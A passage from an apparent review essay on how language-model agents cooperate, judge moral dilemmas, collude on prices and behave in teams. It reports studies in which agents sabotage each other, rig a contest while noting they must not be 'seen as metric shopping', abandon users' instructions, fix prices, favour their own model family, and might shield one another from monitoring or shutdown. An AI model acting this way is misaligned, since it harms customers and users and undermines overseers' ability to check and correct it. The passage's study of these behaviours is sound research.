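Li and Shirado's explanation also has little to do with human nature. They suggest that models are generous because developers train them to give socially approved answers, and that the reasoning techniques descend partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that reasoning helps a model work out its payoffs. In the public goods game, each 100 points contributed returns only 50 to the contributor, so a model that calculates its own earnings correctly will keep its points. The prompt never told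 the models to maximize their earnings, but in one trial GPT-4o supplied the selfish goal itself when it broke the problem into five steps and ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest".

The size of reasoning's effect on cooperation depends on the comparison. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so the gap between them can't all be due to reasoning. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, but their results differ. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Switching on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning lowered that model's cooperation by only 6 percentage points.

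Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar divide in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens per round. OpenAI's o1-mini, which does, contributed an average of 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer.

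But OpenAI's o3-mini gave more when it was set to reason more. It contributed 9.3 tokens when set to reason briefly, 11.1 at the medium setting and 12.6 at the highest, although the last figure comes from a single run. The agents at the highest setting earned the least, partly because they spent more on punishing each other.

All these models are now old. The newer models Affonso tested differed widely in how often they cooperated, and longer reasoning helped some groups in Rehm's fishing game avoid starvation. The findings are a good reason to retest a model's cooperativeness when its developer changes how it reasons, but they do not establish that reasoning makes artificial agents selfish in general.

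### Moral verdicts that depend on the wording

People tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by failing to act. Psychologists call this omission bias, and Cheung and colleagues (2025) found it stronger in language models than in humans. A designer who expected human-like judgments would therefore get an agent that too often recommends doing nothing.

Such comparisons assume that a model has a stable tendency to measure. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested this assumption by repeating a 2025 study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The 2025 study had found that a reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which seemed to match the claim that people become more utilitarian when they deliberate.

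GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 14% of the time when given the original prompt, which named the trolley problem without describing it. This rose to 100% when Himmelreich described the situation in full, and to 99% when he kept the short prompt but asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". GPT-4o had refused or avoided the original question 69% of the time, so its low score mostly reflected a tendency to avoid giving advice. With either new wording, all four models he tested endorsed pulling the lever at least 94% of the time.

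Some of the difference remained in the footbridge version, where saving five people means pushing someone to their death. Given a full description, the reasoning model o3-mini endorsed pushing 71% of the time and o3 did so 43% of the time, while the two models that answered directly never did. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the two that answered directly, called pushing permissible 92% of the time. These answers may be consistent, since a person can think an act permissible without recommending it. It is more worrying that GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" to the trolley problem when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

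Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, made a cleaner comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same five models. Across 100 scenarios, this changed 1% of verdicts in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and up to 9% in Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios varied when Madur repeated the same question. Reasoning more often changed the moral theory that a model named as its justification, in 9 to 19% of scenarios. Some models reasoned little even with reasoning switched on. Claude wrote an average of 33 tokens of reasoning, roughly a sentence or two, while Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639.

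Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested whether models' advice is consistent, which avoids having to decide which answers are right. They simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks for advice on one of 200 dilemmas and raises one consideration for an action and one against it. Since the considerations are the same in either order, the advice should be the same too. They compare a model that fails this test to one that answers 4 to 3 + 1 but 5 to 1 + 3.

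Changing the order of the considerations altered 13 to 22% of verdicts, depending on the model, and presenting them over several messages instead of one altered 10 to 24%. The four models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, ignored irrelevant remarks about the weather. But when the user stated a preference, their judgments moved towards it by up to 6.5% on average, and they adapted their reasons as well as their conclusions. Some of the changed verdicts may be random, because cost limited the researchers to one run of each conversation.

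The order of the options can also affect people's moral choices, so inconsistency alone does not separate models from humans. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more basic property called transitivity. If a model treats harming someone as worse than cheating, and cheating as worse than disloyalty, it should treat harming someone as worse than disloyalty. If it instead treats disloyalty as worse than harming someone, no ranking of the three acts fits its choices, so it cannot be choosing by how wrong it considers each act. Earlier research found that people's moral judgments are transitive once the analysis allows for some random variation.

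Wasson and colleagues asked five models to choose the worse of two violations for every pair of seven moral principles. Each model completed twelve sets of these choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two option orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the principles predicted the more likely choice in every pair. A ranking predicted at least 90% of the choices in every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

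Four of the five models produced a clean ranking when each model's answers were averaged over all twelve sets. Physical harm came first and disloyalty last, as for most people. The table uses an invented example to show how averaging can produce such a ranking. It gives the probability that a model judges the first act in each pair to be worse.

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
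|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Set 2 | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In Set 1, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, which forms a cycle. Set 2 reverses the cycle. Yet the average ranks A above B and B above C, an order the model followed in neither set. In the actual data, no averaged ranking for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek or Grok matched any of that model's individual sets.

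These models had to answer without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made their choices more orderly. The study still undermines a common kind of evidence for transfer, the finding that a model's moral judgments, when averaged, resemble the human average.

### Matching answers without a matching mechanism

Dillion and colleagues (2023) reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* that a model's moral ratings closely followed people's average ratings. The model may weigh harm and intention much as people do, or its training text may have contained many similar cases along with people's reactions to them. Both explanations predict the same answers to familiar questions, so the match cannot show which is correct.

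Changing a question's wording can help show whether a model judges as people do or relies on how closely a sentence resembles familiar ones. Most people who approve of returning a wallet to its owner will judge the act differently if "owner" becomes "thief". A model that relied on resemblance might not, because only one word has changed. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that when small changes in wording greatly altered the meaning, models' responses diverged notably from people's. This was true even of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments.

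Their test complements the ones that reorder or paraphrase a question. A good judge should give the same answer when only the presentation changes, but a different answer when the meaning changes. A model that ignores details could pass the reordering and paraphrasing tests, but it would fail this one.

Language models can also cooperate about as much as people do but enforce cooperation differently. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared their models with people who had played a similar game in 2006. People contributed 18.3 tokens on average and Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7, and nearly all the people and Llama agents ended up in the group with sanctions. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while Llama punished about once for every 17 rewards. A platform that removed the option to reward would therefore take away nearly all of Llama's enforcement, while people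 could still punish, which was their main way of enforcing cooperation.

The mechanism behind an agent's behaviour matters when a designer wants to predict what the agent will do in untested settings, which is the main reason for borrowing from psychology. A designer who only needs the agent to behave well in one fixed setting could ignore the mechanism and test the agent there.

### What a good test of transfer requires

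A test should start from an independently replicated finding about humans and state which people the finding describes. Han and colleagues note that models have been better substitutes for people in Western, educated and rich societies than elsewhere, so an agent that matches American students may not match the users it will serve.

Researchers comparing people with agents should give both the same game, information and stated goal, and vary only the factor under test. In Tonini and Galke's experiment, telling agents in all three conditions to maximize their personal scores would have separated the effect of rivalry from the effect of a new goal. Researchers should also compare how behaviour changes between conditions, because two groups that each cooperate half the time may respond differently when their neighbours become permanent.

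Researchers should ask each question in several wordings, some that preserve its meaning and some that change it. They should also repeat identical questions, including on different days, to learn how much answers vary by chance. Himmelreich sent the same trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. He recommends counting refusals separately from moral judgments. He also warns that repeated answers from one model are not independent as answers from different people are. A thousand answers from one model can measure that model precisely but provide little evidence about other models.

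The analysis should look for a pattern in each set of answers before averaging across sets. It should also make a prediction that would fail if the mechanism were different, such as what happens when punishment becomes more expensive or rewards are no longer available.

Finally, the test has to cover the agent that people will use. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its memory, tools and surroundings as well as its underlying model. A model that keeps promises in a questionnaire may break them when it has a budget, a deadline and other agents to deal with. Developers would need to repeat the test whenever they replaced the model or changed how it reasons.

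## Does cooperating make agents ethical?

An agent that passed all these tests might cooperate reliably with its partners and still treat everyone else badly. In several recent experiments, agents cooperated well but harmed other people by doing so.

### When customers pay

Price-fixing is the clearest case of unethical cooperation. Anthropic's pricing agents worked in groups of three to eight. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a channel, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

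Agents can also avoid competing by dividing up a market. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model each run a firm that chose how much to make of two products. The firms could not communicate, and each could make one product a little more cheaply than its rival. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product. Customers' surplus, the gap between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its competitive level. Neither firm returned to the product it had given up, even though doing so would have been profitable in the short run. Agents still colluded when the cost difference was only 2%, so that difference is unlikely to explain why they split the market.

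However, high prices do not prove that agents have a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) argues that a cartel lasts only if a member that undercuts the others is punished. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that punishes the cut will lower its own price instead of staying at 1.81.

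The researchers prompted nine language models to set prices, and only GPT-5.2 clearly punished the price cut. Others reached high prices through crude rules of thumb. Qwen3-8B charged far more than a monopolist would, but its prices fell to roughly the monopoly level when the researchers multiplied all the amounts of money by ten, a change of units that should not affect a firm's strategy.

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model against two kinds of scripted rival. Against a rival that copied the model's last price, the model learned to keep its price high and never retaliate. Against a rival that kept undercutting, it learned to match the cuts, which is effectively tit-for-tat. When each version played a copy of itself, both could earn nearly the full profits of a cartel, but only the second could enforce them, and it did so in four of nine training runs. The same reciprocity that protects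 an agent from exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma also makes it better at sustaining a cartel.

### Making peace at a user's expense

Anthropic also gave agents tasks that could not all be completed. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

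Newer models were better at ending the conflict. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others or with no settlement. But Mythos-class models often shut out their rivals before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more considerate.

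In many of the truces, the agents apologized, repaired the damage and asked a person to decide. Other truces are harder to approve of. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent writing in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version, and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, without the agents having asked the users whether they accepted the contest.

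### Teams that lose sight of ethics

Agents on the same team share a goal, so they have less reason to fight. They might also catch each other's ethical lapses. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving twelve tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model.

Ten of the tasks asked for business advice, each based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalized. The other two asked for software. One program had to recommend news articles when false ones attracted more views, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

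Language models graded the business proposals on commercial value and on how well they fit Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The software's "ethics" scores were based on the share of false articles and of missed sepsis cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents across the tasks. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and its data showed that poorer customers brought in the most through late fees and refinancing. The single agent refused to target those customers and proposed fairer products. The team proposed to find them by postcode and prepare documents that would defend the bank against regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

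Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but refusals explain only part of the gap. In the business tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on the graders' seven-point scale, and by 2.27 with refusals excluded. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had produced them gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams' proposals.

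Much of the trouble came from ordinary teamwork. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering how the plan would affect people. Some agents with broader roles objected, but their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Others went along with an unethical suggestion and added a caveat. The agents' helpfulness to each other weakened the habit of refusing that Anthropic had trained into each one.

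Some of the failures were mistakes rather than choices. In one run of the news task, one agent documented the aim as reducing misinformation, while another wrote a formula that moved false articles up the list. Of the top 50 articles, 88% were false, compared with 20% for a single agent.

Anthropic found a related weakness in groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as job candidates. The facts all the agents shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. For most models, groups chose correctly in 17 to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, so newer models may be better at listening to a lone dissenter.

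The ethics gap between teams and single agents also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the business tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task, it stayed at 0.14 because single agents and teams improved equally. The gap was small with GPT-4.1, largely because its single agents also scored poorly on ethics. Teams are therefore not always less ethical than single agents, but a developer cannot certify a team by testing one of its members. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson draws the same conclusion from events outside the laboratory.

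### Caring about other agents

Concern for others may be a better foundation for ethics than skill at cooperating, but that depends on whom the agent is concerned about. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examined whether models act as if other models could be benefited or harmed. The study measured only behaviour, not whether models have any welfare, which researchers disagree about.

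Cassel and colleagues tested five models in seven settings. In one, an agent could give up its places in a queue for computing time so that another agent could finish its work. Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard for the other agent in 38% of cases on average, and the other models in 27 to 32%.

Models often treated subordinates better than peers. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted a subordinate 43% of the time but a peer only 14% of the time. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a manager may feel more responsible for those it directs. But the subordinate had received insulting comments on its work, while the peer was stuck on a difficult proof, so the insults could also explain the difference. Kimi K3 supported both about equally, and Grok 4.3 hardly ever comforted either.

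Claude and Gemini also showed more regard for models from their own family. To separate the effect of a model's name from that of its behaviour, the researchers changed the labels in a setting where Claude could share resources. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude, but only 15% of the time with another copy of itself labelled as GPT. It usually explained that sharing was efficient, or that it refused because it needed to focus on its own task, without mentioning the label. If a lender's agent had this bias, customers could get worse terms because their own agents ran on a model from another family.

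Cassel and colleagues think such regard could make AI systems safer or more dangerous. Agents that consider each other may avoid conflicts like the one over the shared program, and agents that others treat well may behave more predictably. But developers keep models safe partly by monitoring, modifying and shutting them down, and an agent that saw these measures as harmful might try to protect another model from them. Some safety methods also use one model to check another's work, and these methods fail if the two models cooperate against the people in charge.

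Researchers have not established that welfare regard leads to collusion of this kind. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) raises the possibility that agents value each other only as a means to their own goals. If so, they would help similar agents because those agents are more likely to share their goals. In mid-2026, OpenAI agents cooperated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but it is unclear whether concern for each other played any part.

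### Loyalty and harmful norms among people

People favour their own groups, and the loyalty that makes them good colleagues can impair their judgement of what the group is doing. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites research in which artificial agents placed in human groups reduced this favouritism and encouraged people to help outsiders. But it also cites evidence that people may act more dishonestly when they delegate to AI, so a manager who would not fix prices in person might let an agent do it.

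Sanctions can make the problem worse because, as the Centre for Human Progress notes, they can uphold harmful customs as well as cooperation. A cartel, for instance, punishes a firm that cuts its price. Similarly, in Shen and colleagues' teams, agents that raised ethical concerns lost influence over the proposal. The other agents may not have meant this as a punishment, but it had much the same effect.

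Agents that learn norms from each other would have the same problem. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents earn a reward for punishing whatever their group already punishes, so in a cartel they could learn to punish price cuts. A norm may therefore be stable, popular and well enforced without benefiting anyone outside the group.

### Counting the people outside

One remedy is to include outsiders in what an agent tries to achieve. Suppose two pricing agents face the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 used earlier, and "cooperating" means keeping the price high. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus w times everyone else's. Whatever its partner does, an agent that keeps its price high loses 1 point and gives its partner 3. If each high price also takes h points from customers, keeping the price high is better when

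w (3 − h) > 1

If the designer leaves customers out, h is zero and any agent with w above one third will fix prices. Making the agent care more about its partner only strengthens the cartel. If the designer counts customers and sets w to 1, the agent undercuts its partner once h is above 2. At that point, customers lose more from two high prices than the 4 points the firms gain together.

The designer still has to know who the outsiders are and how much they lose. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that many systems pursuing their own objectives in a shared environment produce effects that none of those objectives covers. It adds that an arrangement lasts only while the parties accept it, which is a reason to give the people affected some control instead of relying on a designer's estimate of h.

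There is little direct evidence on this remedy, and some of it is discouraging. The instructions for Shen and colleagues' news task set a limit of 5% misinformation, yet the single agent in their example reached 20% and the team 88%. Including the public's interest in the instructions was not enough to keep either within the limit. In a team, every agent whose work affects the level of misinformation also has to receive the limit.

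Changes to training look more promising. Anderson describes a simulated business in which Claude formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and it disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. But an agent without the training may be easier to exploit. Anderson expects developers to struggle to produce agents that are hard to exploit but don't collude or start needless conflicts.

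### Writing down a standard of fairness

Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna plan to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness, such as those of contractualism. Shen and colleagues' graders have already used a written standard to score business proposals, and their scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.57). The graders could therefore detect a problem that higher business scores would have hidden.

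A written standard does less to control agents that have a reason to ignore it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran 90 simulations of a market like Lin and colleagues' under each of three regimes. Without any rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the agents' prompts only reduced this to 44.4%, while using software to monitor and fine the firms reduced it to 5.6%.

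Garra (2026) reports a larger effect from a prompt in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing firms, with instructions to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. In the table, a price level of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

| Intervention | Price level | Runs above the competitive price |
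|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalties that grow with overcharging | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Extra seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

Garra's warning that someone was monitoring the market may have worked better than a ban because it suggested that the agents could get caught. The two studies also used different models and games, and seven runs per condition are too few for precise estimates.

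### Institutions around the agents

The stronger results in both experiments came from changing what the agents earned or whom they faced. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' software checked for signs that the firms were dividing the market, such as one firm making nearly all of a product. It issued warnings first, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, and it could suspend a firm that persisted. Firms could earn relief by competing again. The software issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so it restrained the agents more through frequent enforcement than through the threat of it.

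These results probably overstate the benefit to customers. The software fined firms for concentrating on one product, and the researchers measured collusion with the same statistics. Two firms could score well by each making both products while keeping total output low and prices high. The firms' profits fell by 16%, but the fines caused some of that drop.

Garra's penalties were based on how much firms overcharged. The simulation kept a running total of how far each firm had priced above the competitive level, multiplied it by a probability of detection that rose with market prices, and subtracted the result from the firm's profit. The agents never saw this formula and had to learn from their lower profits. Such a penalty can work whether agents are enforcing a cartel or misreading the market. A rule against retaliation would not affect the many models in Tran and Yu's study that charged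 high prices without retaliating.

Regulators could also try to keep agents from becoming too alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents running the same model set prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one agent optimized only for short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a large version of a model with a smaller one lowered the markup only to 21%, because the smaller model followed the larger one's pricing.

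Adding a third agent raised the markup to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Garra's third seller lowered prices, probably because it set its prices at random and could not join the collusion. Adding a competitor may therefore raise prices if it runs the same kind of agent as the others.

Rules against collusion can also block cooperation that harms nobody. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' software treated several firms changing their output in the same direction at once as one warning sign, but honest firms also do this when demand changes. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents had to send any request to change another agent's resources through an administrator. The agents stopped making direct requests, but cooperation also fell, and the agents in charge of the resources still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel.

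These institutions, like a village's sanctions, enforce whatever rule their operators choose. A platform that took a share of its sellers' profits could use the same software to fine sellers who cut prices.
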